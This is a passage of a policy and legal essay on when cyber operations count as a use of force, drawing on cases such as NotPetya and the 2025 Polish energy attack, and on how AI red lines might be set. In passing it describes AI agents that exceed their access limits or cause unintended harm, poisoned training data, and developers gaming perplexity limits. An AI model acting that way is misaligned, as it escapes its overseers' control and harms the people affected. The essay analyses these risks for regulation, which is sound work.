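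The law on force would treat the model as a tool and the operation as the act of whoever used it. A red line about harm "caused by the AI" would also require investigators to work out what the model contributed. Under the but-for test, they would have to compare the result with what the same people would have achieved without the model. A state's hackers might have broken in anyway with more staff and time, in which case the model caused the operation's speed and scale but perhaps not the intrusion itself.

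Competing models make this worse. If any of five models could have given the same help, removing one would not have prevented the harm, so its developer could deny having caused it. This is the same problem as with the two intruders. California's SB 53 largely avoids it because a model only has to "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, and several models can each do that.

The other difficulty is that a person's deliberate choice comes between the model and the harm. Lawyers often treat such a choice as breaking the chain of causation, but they need not do so when the choice was foreseeable. Marques argues that known techniques for manipulating AI systems can't easily be called unforeseeable, and the same reasoning covers well-known ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Foreseeability therefore works fairly well as a standard in this pattern, since a developer can test in advance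 how much a model would help someone misuse it, even without knowing who that person will be.

Drafters could also avoid the causal question, as the Nicaragua judges did over the arming of the contras. Schmitt and Pakkam note that the judges did not need to hold the United States legally responsible for the contras' own attacks. A rule against supplying expert help with a weapon would similarly apply whether or not anyone later used it, but the rule would be based on conduct rather than effects.

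### An agent causes harm nobody asked for

The Australian Army Research Centre describes a hypothetical "AI Stuxnet". The real Stuxnet, malware that damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges, followed fixed rules, and its designers knew precisely what computers it would encounter. The hypothetical version is given only a goal, to disrupt the computers that run the centrifuges, and works out the steps itself. If it behaved unpredictably and did enough damage in another country, the state that launched it would have used force there, even though nobody had chosen that target.

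Factual causation is usually simple in such cases, because the harm would not have happened without the agent. "Caused by the AI" would have to mean that the harm came from steps the agent selected, not from an instruction to do harm. The rule would also have to specify whether the developer, the customer who deployed the agent, or both are responsible.

Foreseeability is the hard part of linking a harm to an agent's act, because the particular act may have been one that nobody could have predicted. A rule that requires the particular act to have been foreseeable gives the best excuse to the developer that understands its system least. A looser rule, which requires only that someone could have foreseen the agent doing something harmful, would exclude nothing, because everyone knows that agents can be unpredictable.

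A workable foreseeability standard would have to apply to kinds of behaviour rather than specific incidents. A developer may be unable to predict which network an agent will enter, but if the agent ignored limits on its access in one test out of 500, unauthorised entry is a foreseeable result of running it a million times. The standard would not cover kinds of failure that no test has revealed.

Marques would hold states responsible for predictable harm from systems they deploy without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision. Margulies, who describes autonomous agents as brittle and often unexplainable, suggests precautions that would serve as evidence of due care. They include mapping an adversary's network beforehand, having a second system monitor the agent, repairing damage afterwards, and regularly reviewing the agent's performance. States that took these precautions would receive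 some leeway if the effects went further than the law normally allows.

These are sensible proposals, but they replace a question about effects with one about conduct. They also rely on good tests. According to the Lieber Institute's summary of a November 2025 workshop on AI and cyber operations, participants warned that the available tests often add little certainty about whether an AI system is reliable.

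The alternative is to drop foreseeability and make whoever deploys an agent responsible for any harm it does. States accepted such a rule for spacecraft in a 1972 convention, which requires the launching state to pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was at fault. Applied to AI agents, the rule would be a harsh basis for punishment but a reasonable one for compensation.

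### Many systems contribute to a diffuse harm

Suppose ten companies offer AI assistants that sometimes reassure people who should see a doctor. Deaths from a certain illness rise from 10,000 a year to 10,600, and studies rule out every other explanation for the increase. The assistants have caused 600 deaths, but nobody can tell which ones. Without more information about a patient who died, the chance that an assistant caused the death is 600 in 10,600, or about 6 per cent, so no family could show that an assistant was probably the cause.

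The but-for test also fails for each company. If one of them withdrew its assistant, most of its users would switch to another, and the total would hardly change. The cyber rule on accumulation does not apply, because it covers attackers who act in concert, and these companies are competitors.

Foreseeability is less of a problem here than with a single agent. A company can't predict which answer will mislead which patient, but it can measure how often its assistant gives bad advice and multiply by the number of users. Factual causation, however, is missing. "Caused by the AI" would have to mean that a system added to the risk, with each company answering for its share. In 1980 California's Supreme Court took a similar approach for women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. Many could not identify the manufacturer, so the court allowed them to claim from several manufacturers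 in proportion to market share.

Shares are harder to calculate when the systems affect one another. The November 2025 workshop discussed attackers who plant false data in a language model's training material. If other developers use that model to write code for their own systems, the fault spreads and becomes harder to trace with each step. A market share would not measure how much each developer contributed to that spread.

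### A difference of degree or of kind

During much of 2025 and early 2026, lawyers discussed whether AI changes the legal problem or only enlarges it. At a symposium in September 2025, a panel led by the Lieber Institute concluded that AI mainly enlarges it. The Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) reports that the panel thought an operation's consequences determine whether it is an attack, so whether AI was used may not matter. But people who use AI would have to consider possible machine errors earlier and more thoroughly.

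The workshop two months later was more divided. Some participants argued that AI would not change the range of effects a cyber operation can have. Others answered that AI systems are developing quickly and are hard to understand, and that there may soon be more operations than states can defend against. The Lieber Institute nevertheless concluded that there are "no qualitative differences" that would challenge the existing legal regimes. It also warned that people who use malware that writes or changes its own code may be less able to foresee the results.

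That warning weakens the conclusion. AI may not create new kinds of harm, but a rule that depends on foresight works less well as harms become harder to predict. Eventually that added difficulty, though only a difference of degree, will change how some cases are decided.

Both groups were also discussing armed conflict, in which a state or a commander is responsible for the system. The Australian Army Research Centre, which likewise finds no novel legal issues, assumes throughout that a state carried out the operation. When the responsible party is already known, existing law can work despite a great deal of uncertainty about how a system behaves. A company's agent may have a developer, a customer and several software suppliers behind it, so a red line would have to name the responsible party.

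## How governments have applied the test to real cyber operations

Many governments have published an effects test for cyber operations, but they have almost never publicly applied it to a real operation. After a serious operation, they usually name a culprit, condemn the behaviour and impose sanctions, without stating whether the operation was a use of force.

### Estonia and Stuxnet

In late April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. For about three weeks afterwards, attackers flooded the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with so much traffic that users could not reach them. Schmitt and Pakkam note that most of the hostile activity came from Russian territory. The attacks caused no deaths or physical damage, so they look like the kind of inconvenience that the Tallinn experts place below the use of force. However, Schmitt wrote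 in 2010 that the operations, taken together, arguably did reach that threshold if Russia was legally responsible for them.

Estonia's foreign minister accused the Kremlin of involvement, but Estonia never described the operations as an armed attack. Its defence minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, said in May 2007 that NATO did not yet regard cyberattacks as clear military action, so Article 5 would not automatically apply. Russia refused Estonia's request for legal help in tracing the attackers, and an Estonian court eventually fined one student. The Tallinn experts later agreed that the operations did not amount to an armed attack.

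Stuxnet, malware that came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by making them spin at destructive speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Wrecking the same machines with explosives would plainly have been a use of force, and the Tallinn experts agreed that Stuxnet was one too. They disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack. Some thought the damage was grave enough, but left open whether the attackers could have justified it as self-defence against an imminent Iranian attack.

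Iran therefore had a stronger legal case than any other victim of a known cyber operation at that time, but it did not claim a right of self-defence. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad played down the damage in November 2010, when he acknowledged that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. The United States and Israel, which most experts believe built Stuxnet, have never officially admitted it. Since neither side wanted to discuss the law, other governments had no need to take a position.

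### NotPetya

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid the NotPetya malware in an update to an accounting program that most Ukrainian companies used. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The malware spread from Ukrainian offices through corporate networks to other countries, where it halted port terminals of the Danish shipping company Maersk and production at the American drug company Merck. The White House estimated the losses at $10 billion, the figure usually cited.

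Some factors favor calling NotPetya a use of force, since the economic harm was enormous and quick, and a state's own military caused it. Others weigh against it, because NotPetya mostly destroyed data, which companies could restore or replace, and much of the damage fell on firms that were probably not the intended targets. A lawyer who counts grave economic harm or loss of function could call it a use of force, but one who looks for death, injury or physical damage would hesitate.

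In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The White House called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history and promised consequences, and sanctions followed. Apparently no government called it a use of force. A British minister said the attack showed disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty, but three months later the British Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said he was not persuaded that international law contained a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. So on its own view of the law, Britain had condemned the attack without identifying a rule that Russia had broken.

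The French building-materials company Saint-Gobain lost about €250 million in sales to NotPetya. Two years later, France announced that economic damage could make a cyber operation an armed attack, but it has apparently never said whether NotPetya would have qualified.

Unlike Denmark and the United States, Ukraine had been in an armed conflict with Russia since 2014. It had less reason to raise the question because it did not need a cyber operation to show that Russia was using force.

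### The Merck insurance case

Merck's losses from NotPetya led to one of the few judgments on whether a cyber operation was warlike. The malware disabled about 40,000 of the company's computers, and Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. The insurers cited an exclusion for losses from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents.

A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and the state's appeals court agreed in May 2023. It held that the exclusion required military action, and so did not cover an attack on a civilian company that sold accounting software to civilian customers, whether or not a government was behind the attack. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear their appeal.

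The ruling is weak evidence about Article 2(4), because New Jersey courts read insurance exclusions narrowly, against the insurers who rely on them. But the judges looked at the kind of action and the kind of target, and the size of the loss did not affect their answer. Their reasoning is closer to the instrument and target approaches than to an effects test, which would have started with the $1.4 billion loss.

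Insurers then changed their contracts. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members that from the end of March 2023 new standalone cyber policies would have to exclude certain state-backed cyberattacks. The exclusion had to cover attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. This set an effects threshold for non-physical harm, a subject on which governments had mostly hedged. Lloyd's also required each policy to set out how the parties would decide which state was responsible. People will still argue about "significantly", but an insurer loses money when a threshold is unclear, so it has an incentive to define one, and governments mostly lack that incentive.

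### Costa Rica and Albania

In April 2022 Conti, a Russian-speaking criminal group, broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other public bodies. It stole and encrypted their data, and the government refused to pay a ransom. Tax and customs systems stayed down for weeks, and traders went back to paper forms. At the end of May another group's ransomware forced the public health service to switch off its computers, and thousands of patients missed appointments. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency and said the country was at war.

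These effects were worse than those in Estonia, and some governments would probably weigh them seriously under the test. Norway, for example, looks for severe disruption to the functioning of the state. But nobody has shown that a state directed the criminals, so Article 2(4) did not apply, and Chaves's remark about war had no legal effect.

Albania suffered less harm from a cyberattack in July 2022, but it blamed a state, Iran, which denied responsibility. The attackers encrypted and wiped government systems, and the online portal through which Albanians get most public services went down. In September Prime Minister Edi Rama broke off diplomatic relations and gave the Iranian embassy's staff 24 hours to leave. He said that the damage was minimal compared with what the attackers had wanted, and that they had not irreversibly wiped any data. On those facts, most lawyers would put the operation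 below the use-of-force threshold.

The United States accused Iran of disregarding a norm against damaging critical infrastructure. UN members have endorsed that norm, but it is voluntary and does not come from the Charter. NATO expressed solidarity. Rama later said that Albania had considered invoking Article 5 but had not wanted to tell its allies what to do. Albania instead broke off diplomatic relations with Iran, which a state may do at any time without any finding about force.

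### The attack on Poland's energy sector

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team. At the wind and solar farms, they damaged the built-in software of the controllers that connect the farms to the grid operator. The operator lost remote control, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, the intruders had spent a long time inside the network, stealing information and gaining control of privileged accounts. They then tried to launch a program that wipes data, but the plant's security software blocked it.

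In August 2026 CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) described an attack on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. There the attackers did stop machinery, shutting down a steam turbine and a water treatment system and interrupting the production of heat and electricity. The operators reacted quickly, so the outage was short and customers kept their heating. Investigators took more than three months to find that the attackers had got in through a closed mobile-data network whose settings let any device on it communicate with the others.

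The attack probably falls short of a use of force when judged by its actual effects. Some devices broke, but no customer lost heat or power, and the example in Poland's own 2022 position was permanent and significant damage to a power plant. The case is much stronger under the Australian and French positions, which count intended harm, because leaving half a million people without heating in a Polish winter could have caused deaths. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study by the European think tank Interface, also illustrates why the season matters, comparing a short power cut in Rome on a mild autumn afternoon with one in Kyiv in sub-zero cold.

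CERT Polska compared the attacks to deliberate arson, but the comparison is of limited help in classifying them, because Poland has also accused Russia of real arson and apparently did not call it a use of force. In May 2025, Poland blamed Russian intelligence services for the fire that had destroyed a large Warsaw shopping centre a year earlier, and it closed a Russian consulate in response. Governments' reluctance to classify sabotage may therefore have little to do with whether it involves computers.

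Governments took half a year to jointly name a culprit. In January, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said only that Russian intelligence services might have been involved, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. CERT Polska's technical evidence pointed to a group linked to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, while the security firms ESET and Dragos had suspected a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

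In July the EU and Britain publicly blamed Centre 16. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* statement described sabotage of critical infrastructure and called on Russia to respect international law. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* called the attack "reckless" and said it had failed but could have left 500,000 people without electricity, although CERT Polska had written about heat rather than electricity. NATO called Russia's cyber activities "a threat to Allied security" (full text in HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities*). The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) went slightly further and referred to actions "violating international law", but it did not name the rule they violated.

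None of the four statements contains the words "use of force" or "armed attack", or mentions Article 5. The EU imposed sanctions on nine people and four organisations, and Britain on 24 people and organisations, for a range of Russian activities. Yet Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska's team, told reporters that he knew of no other destructive cyberattack on the energy sector of a NATO or EU country, according to WTOP. Of recent operations, this one was the most likely to make the allies apply the test in public.

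### The power cut in Caracas

On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed targets in Venezuela and captured President Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said the lights of Caracas had largely gone out because of "a certain expertise" that the United States had. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said Cyber Command and Space Command had helped clear a path for the raid. US officials told *The New York Times* that cyberattacks had cut the power and disrupted air-defence radars, according to SecurityWeek.

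However, videos and photographs show bullet holes, fires and wrecked equipment at three or more substations, and the specialists interviewed for CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* thought this damage could explain the outages by itself. The outages also seem to have affected only parts of the city, and they lasted a couple of hours, which fits physical damage better than a cyber operation. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, lists graphite bombs, the kind in Adams's comparison, as another possible cause.

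The Pentagon has not confirmed that a cyberattack caused the blackout. In September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, credited the agency's cyber operations with the intelligence that located Maduro (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*). Ellis was describing espionage, so his statement does not establish what caused the blackout.

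The United States had dropped bombs and landed troops in Venezuela, so the scale-and-effects test was not needed to decide whether it had used force. Four days later, Oxford professor Janina Dill (2026) cited Article 2(4) of the UN Charter and wrote that it was "barely contested" that the operation had violated international law. Lawyers writing for Just Security, an online legal forum, presumed that the American justification would be self-defence against drug trafficking. The Justice Department's published legal opinion on the raid addressed only American law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC’s Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* (2026).

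If a cyber operation did cut power to some parts of Venezuela while missiles cut it to others, the two methods had the same effect on the same night. Governments could have used the case to say whether a power cut caused by a cyber operation is a use of force on its own. But the attacker did not want to explain its methods, and the distinction hardly mattered to Venezuela.

### Efrony and Shany's eleven cases

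In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, published in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2018, Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany studied whether states accepted the rules of the first Tallinn Manual in practice. They looked at how the governments concerned reacted to eleven cyber operations that took place after the manual came out in 2013.

Efrony and Shany found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules. Governments treated international law as optional, citing it only when it suited them. They kept legal responses separate from political or covert ones, and enforced the law more firmly in some cases than in others. Their interest in legal certainty varied. Efrony and Shany also thought that states might come to view the rules more favourably as their need to coordinate responses grew.

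Eleven cases is a small sample, and researchers can study only operations that become public. A government's silence about Article 2(4) is also hard to interpret, because the government may reject the Tallinn test, or it may accept the test and think the operation fell below the threshold.

Schmitt and Pakkam find that national positions published since then rely heavily on the work of the Tallinn experts. These positions are also evidence of what states accept as law, so Efrony and Shany's doubt that states accept the test now looks dated. Efrony and Shany's findings about how states behave have held up much better. Nearly all the European allies who responded to the attack on Poland had endorsed an effects-based approach, alone or through the EU, yet the allies did not apply it in their joint statements.

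### Why the threshold stays unsettled

Governments seldom explain their silence, so outsiders have to infer the reasons. The most obvious is that many governments want protection from intrusion but also want to intrude on others. A government that calls a temporary power cut a use of force makes it harder to cause one itself. Interface reports that American and British officials have publicly said they will conduct more offensive operations. Secret operations with no stated legal basis also contribute little to customary law. RUSI notes that most governments do not disclose their offensive operations because adversaries would learn from them and access to networks would be harder to keep.

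A public finding also creates pressure to act. If Albania had called the Iranian operation an armed attack, voters and allies would have asked what it planned to do next. Albania might also have had to show its evidence, and such accusations can be badly wrong. In March 2019 most of Venezuela lost power, and 26 people reportedly died. Maduro accused the United States of a cyberattack, which would have been a use of force on almost any reading of the test. Most experts blamed decaying infrastructure and a fire that destroyed transmission lines.

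A simpler explanation is that governments rarely need to decide whether a cyber operation was a use of force. They can impose sanctions, expel diplomats and indict hackers without deciding. The answer matters in practice mainly to a government considering a response with force, and few have wanted to respond that way to a cyber operation.

No court has settled the question either. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance during the Nicaragua case, and neither Russia nor China has one in force. No state has asked the court to rule on a cyber operation. The closest thing to a ruling is still Merck's dispute with its insurers, which concerned the wording of a contract.

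The UN has discussed the subject for more than twenty years. The first Group of Governmental Experts, which the General Assembly requested in 2003, made little progress, and five more followed. Because the groups decide by consensus, they could do little more than acknowledge that the main rules apply, without analysing how, according to Schmitt and Pakkam. In 2017 one group failed to agree on a report, partly because members disagreed about self-defence. Cuba objected to treating the malicious use of computers as equivalent to an armed attack because it feared that this would justify military responses.

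The General Assembly then opened the talks to every member through two working groups, which met from 2019 to 2021 and from 2021 to 2025. The second group agreed to create a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026, according to the EEAS. Shortly before that session, the EU and Britain had accused Russia over the Polish attack. The Global Mechanism also works by consensus, so Russia can block any text on when sabotage of a power station becomes a use of force.

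### Does the ambiguity do any good?

Some of this vagueness may be useful, because an attacker that has to guess where the threshold lies may stay further below it. NATO's July statement, in which the allies promised to respond "at a time and in a manner of our choosing", fits this reasoning. A defender of the present system can add that the operations against Estonia and Albania probably fell below the threshold, and that governments have been right not to call them force. On this view, governments have made few findings of force because there have been few grave operations, and uncertainty about the threshold may have helped keep such operations rare.

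Whether ambiguity deters attacks is hard to test, because nobody can count the attacks it prevented. Stuxnet and NotPetya are evidence that it doesn't. The Tallinn experts unanimously agreed that Stuxnet crossed the lower threshold, and NotPetya caused damage on a scale that few bombing raids match, yet governments did not identify either as a use of force. An attacker who studies that record will probably conclude that it can go quite far. The Interface study similarly finds that operations below armed conflict often have no consequences for the attacker, even when they are unlawful. It proposes seven "red flags", such as physical harm and loss of control over an operation, that should prompt a firm response whether or not lawyers have classified the operation.

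States' own statements are better evidence that views are converging. Government lawyers had no ready answer about how the law applied to the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. Since then, dozens of states have explained how they read the UN Charter's rules on force, and all five permanent members of the Security Council have joined UN reports confirming that those rules apply to cyber operations.

The third edition of the Tallinn Manual should make the remaining differences easier to see. CCDCOE announced it in December 2020 as a five-year revision that would take account of what states had said and done since the second edition, and publication is now due in 2027. The editors will have far more official statements than they had in 2017, but hardly any examples of a government applying those statements to a real operation, which a restatement of the law can't supply.

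### The same pressures on AI red lines

The conflict between protection and freedom of action would probably be at least as strong for AI. Governments that host leading developers also want AI for their own armed forces and intelligence services, so they have a reason to keep any red line vague or to exempt themselves. A red line that applied only to companies would be easier to negotiate, but it would not cover an operation like the one against Poland if a state's own AI agents carried it out.

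AI red lines would also need consensus if states negotiated them in a UN forum with the same rule. A smaller group could move faster, but it might not include the countries where most frontier developers work.

A host government would probably face less pressure to respond to a finding that a company's model had crossed a red line, because the finding would not raise the question of war and the government could deal with the company under its own law. It would still have economic reasons to avoid the finding if thousands of businesses relied on the model. Foreign governments could then accuse it of sheltering the company, as they accuse some states of sheltering ransomware gangs.

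The lack of a court is the easiest cause to remove. States can refuse to appear before the International Court of Justice, but companies usually can't do the same with courts in the countries where they operate. Merck obtained a first ruling on NotPetya within five years of the attack, while governments have still not classified it. National courts might disagree about an AI red line, but later developers could read their decisions.

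After the attack on Poland, governments penalised the culprit and left the legal question open. A regulator would also be unable to do this. In most legal systems, it would have to find that a company had broken a particular rule before fining it or suspending its model, and the company could challenge that finding in court.

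## Consequences or technical features as the basis of an AI rule

A regulator that expects a company to contest its decisions in court has reason to prefer a technical threshold. It can prove from a developer's records how many computing operations went into a model, while proving that the model caused severe harm might take years. The European Union and California both use a threshold based on computing operations to decide which models their laws cover. Critics argue that the number of operations was never a good measure of danger and becomes a worse one each year.

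### Small models with large effects

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, make the case for consequences by setting American controls on computation against the law of war. The mirage is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power behind it, so that a government can prevent misuse by restricting chips. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots.)

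Some military AI models are too small to be covered by any computation threshold that a government would realistically set. Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on chips about a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200. Developers can also use Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, to train a model to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A rule based on consequences could cover such models, because it would treat a drone's image-recognition model and a giant chatbot alike if both contributed to the same deaths.

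A rule based on consequences also states the harm it is meant to prevent, and Gupta and Reddie think this matters politically. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued export rules that classified models largely by the computation used to train them. Four months later, under a new administration, the department announced it would rescind them, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration allowed approved Chinese customers to buy H200 chips under a revenue-sharing arrangement. Officials had never defined the harm they wanted to stop, so, on Gupta and Reddie's account, nobody had to show that the change was safe. That is plausible, but a definition would probably not have kept the rules in place. New York's legislature had defined critical harm with figures, and the state still dropped its ban on deployment.

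Gupta and Reddie find a better model in the law of war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that defines an attack, requires states to assess whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon. Reviewers consider the weapon's foreseeable uses and effects, so a computer virus can count as a weapon even though it has no barrel or explosive.

The law of war has not consistently based its rules on consequences. In 1868 the states that signed the St Petersburg Declaration renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. They wanted to prevent wounds that served no military purpose, but they defined the banned projectiles by weight. That limit became outdated when armies began firing lighter explosive rounds at aircraft, and the International Committee of the Red Cross now describes the customary rule in terms of bullets that explode inside the human body.

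Gupta and Reddie's own definition of AI weaponization is also only partly an effects test. It covers the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to harm bodies, computers or minds. It includes systems that can give one side an "asymmetric advantage" in a conflict, and those that materially help to bring about either result. Half of the definition is therefore a capability-based line, which a model that can design a new pathogen crosses before anyone has used it. The words "asymmetric advantage" extend the definition further, to systems that only help an army organise its supplies.

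### What the computation thresholds count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 applies the term "frontier model" only above 10^26. Both laws count more than the first training run. The EU Act's recitals include all computation used to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's law counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data.

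In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This figure can be compared with California's threshold only if Anthropic counts operations the same way the state does. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports that an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. If that is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

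Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations, which would make them exceptions. The EU's threshold is also a tenth of California's, so its presumption could still cover many of the models that California's definition misses.

The harm figures in SB 53 can't make up for this, because the act defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations contributed to 60 deaths in a cyberattack, the act would not require its developer to report the incident.

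The mismatch grows as developers learn to train more efficiently. Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that efficiency triples every year. After *t* years, a developer can reach the same ability with

$$C(t) = \frac{3 \times 10^{26}}{3^{t}}$$

operations. The ability slips under California's line after one year and under the EU's after a little more than three. These numbers are close to Nesov's guesses for Claude Fable 5.0 and for the gains of 2026, but they are only guesses, and nobody knows whether the pace will last.

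An outdated compute threshold can mislead researchers as well as regulators. Schwab and colleagues used California's threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which countries host a frontier developer. France and Canada did not qualify, because outside estimates put Mistral's and Cohere's models below that threshold. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would also fall below it.

backslashN thinks the disclosure is bad news for proposed international agreements that would verify compliance by monitoring large clusters of chips, because a cluster too small to be on anyone's list might soon be dangerous. Nesov's answer is that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities need, and that the strongest models may still need a great deal.

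Governments can lower a threshold. The European Commission may amend its threshold, and it may also designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of users. But each reduction covers more developers, most of them harmless. This is tolerable if crossing the threshold only means extra paperwork and tests. If crossing it meant a ban, the rule would soon forbid many useful models and still miss some dangerous ones.

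### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a technical line that would take account of efficiency. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, which "gauges how well an AI model predicts the next piece of text" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

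A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. If a test text has *N* fragments and the model gives probability *p_i* to the fragment that really comes next at position *i*, then the loss *L* and the perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's figures, measured on internal code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which is a perplexity of about 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss had fallen to about 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1.

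Perplexity has an advantage over counting operations because it stays the same if a developer finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a third of the computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who is unsure that perplexity is the right metric for pacing but considers it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

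Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity because it describes a model after pretraining and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. The Rupture Brief reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, near 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, so a limit on loss could not have distinguished between them. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a cap on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

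Each company also measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI is not equivalent to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. This is the easiest of the problems to fix. An outside body could test every model on the same text and measure loss per character, since models split text into fragments differently. It would have to keep the text secret, because a model trained on it would look more capable than it was.

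The objection about reinforcement learning has no similar fix. Perplexity is probably a better early warning than computation, but a developer could stay within a perplexity limit and keep making its models more dangerous.

### Concrete lines and the feared risk

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 about AI systems that automate AI research. Twenty counted such automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about red lines, which the study defined as limits that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments.

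One participant, a forecasting researcher, said "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk. A score on a named benchmark is easy to check, but a harmless system might reach the score and a dangerous one might not. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to what people fear, but it is hard to measure, and even a program that optimises other programs might count.

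Participants also had practical worries. A scientist at a frontier company thought that getting people to verify compliance would be "a nightmare". Another participant said that setting a line too early could hinder beneficial work and setting it too late would make it useless. A former company scientist called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is a fair description of a numerical threshold. Almost all participants favoured transparency measures such as mandatory reporting, and five clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds.

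The sample is small and not random. Only 25 of the 182 invited researchers took part, and they spoke before the incidents and disclosures of 2026. The remark about concreteness is still sound, and Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 illustrates it well.

A red line drawn close to the feared outcome is hard to check before that outcome happens. Consequence-based lines have this problem most clearly, because they are drawn at the outcome itself.

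### When harm is the first evidence

A regulator that enforces a rule based only on consequences must either wait for the harm, such as a blackout, or forecast it. An inspector can examine a model's weights, training records and test results before any harm occurs.

Rules that apply only after harm occurs work for many products. Car makers test their brakes partly because they expect to pay for crashes, and a consequence rule could give AI developers the same incentive. The incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the developer could pay. For example, if a company worth $50 billion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is $50 million. If it thinks only of its shareholders, it will spend up to $50 million on prevention, while society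 would want it to spend up to $1 billion.

Enforcement after the fact also can't undo some harms. A developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and a fine can't bring back people killed in an epidemic. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act, which found that the incident rules provide no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. The rules also don't require near misses to be reported.

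National prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A few of the rules about conduct may apply before anyone is hurt, but all of them apply only once someone has used the system in a forbidden way. Whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on choices its developer made in training, possibly on another continent, and by the time a national authority finds an offender, the model may be available everywhere. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

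### Intended effects and imminent attack

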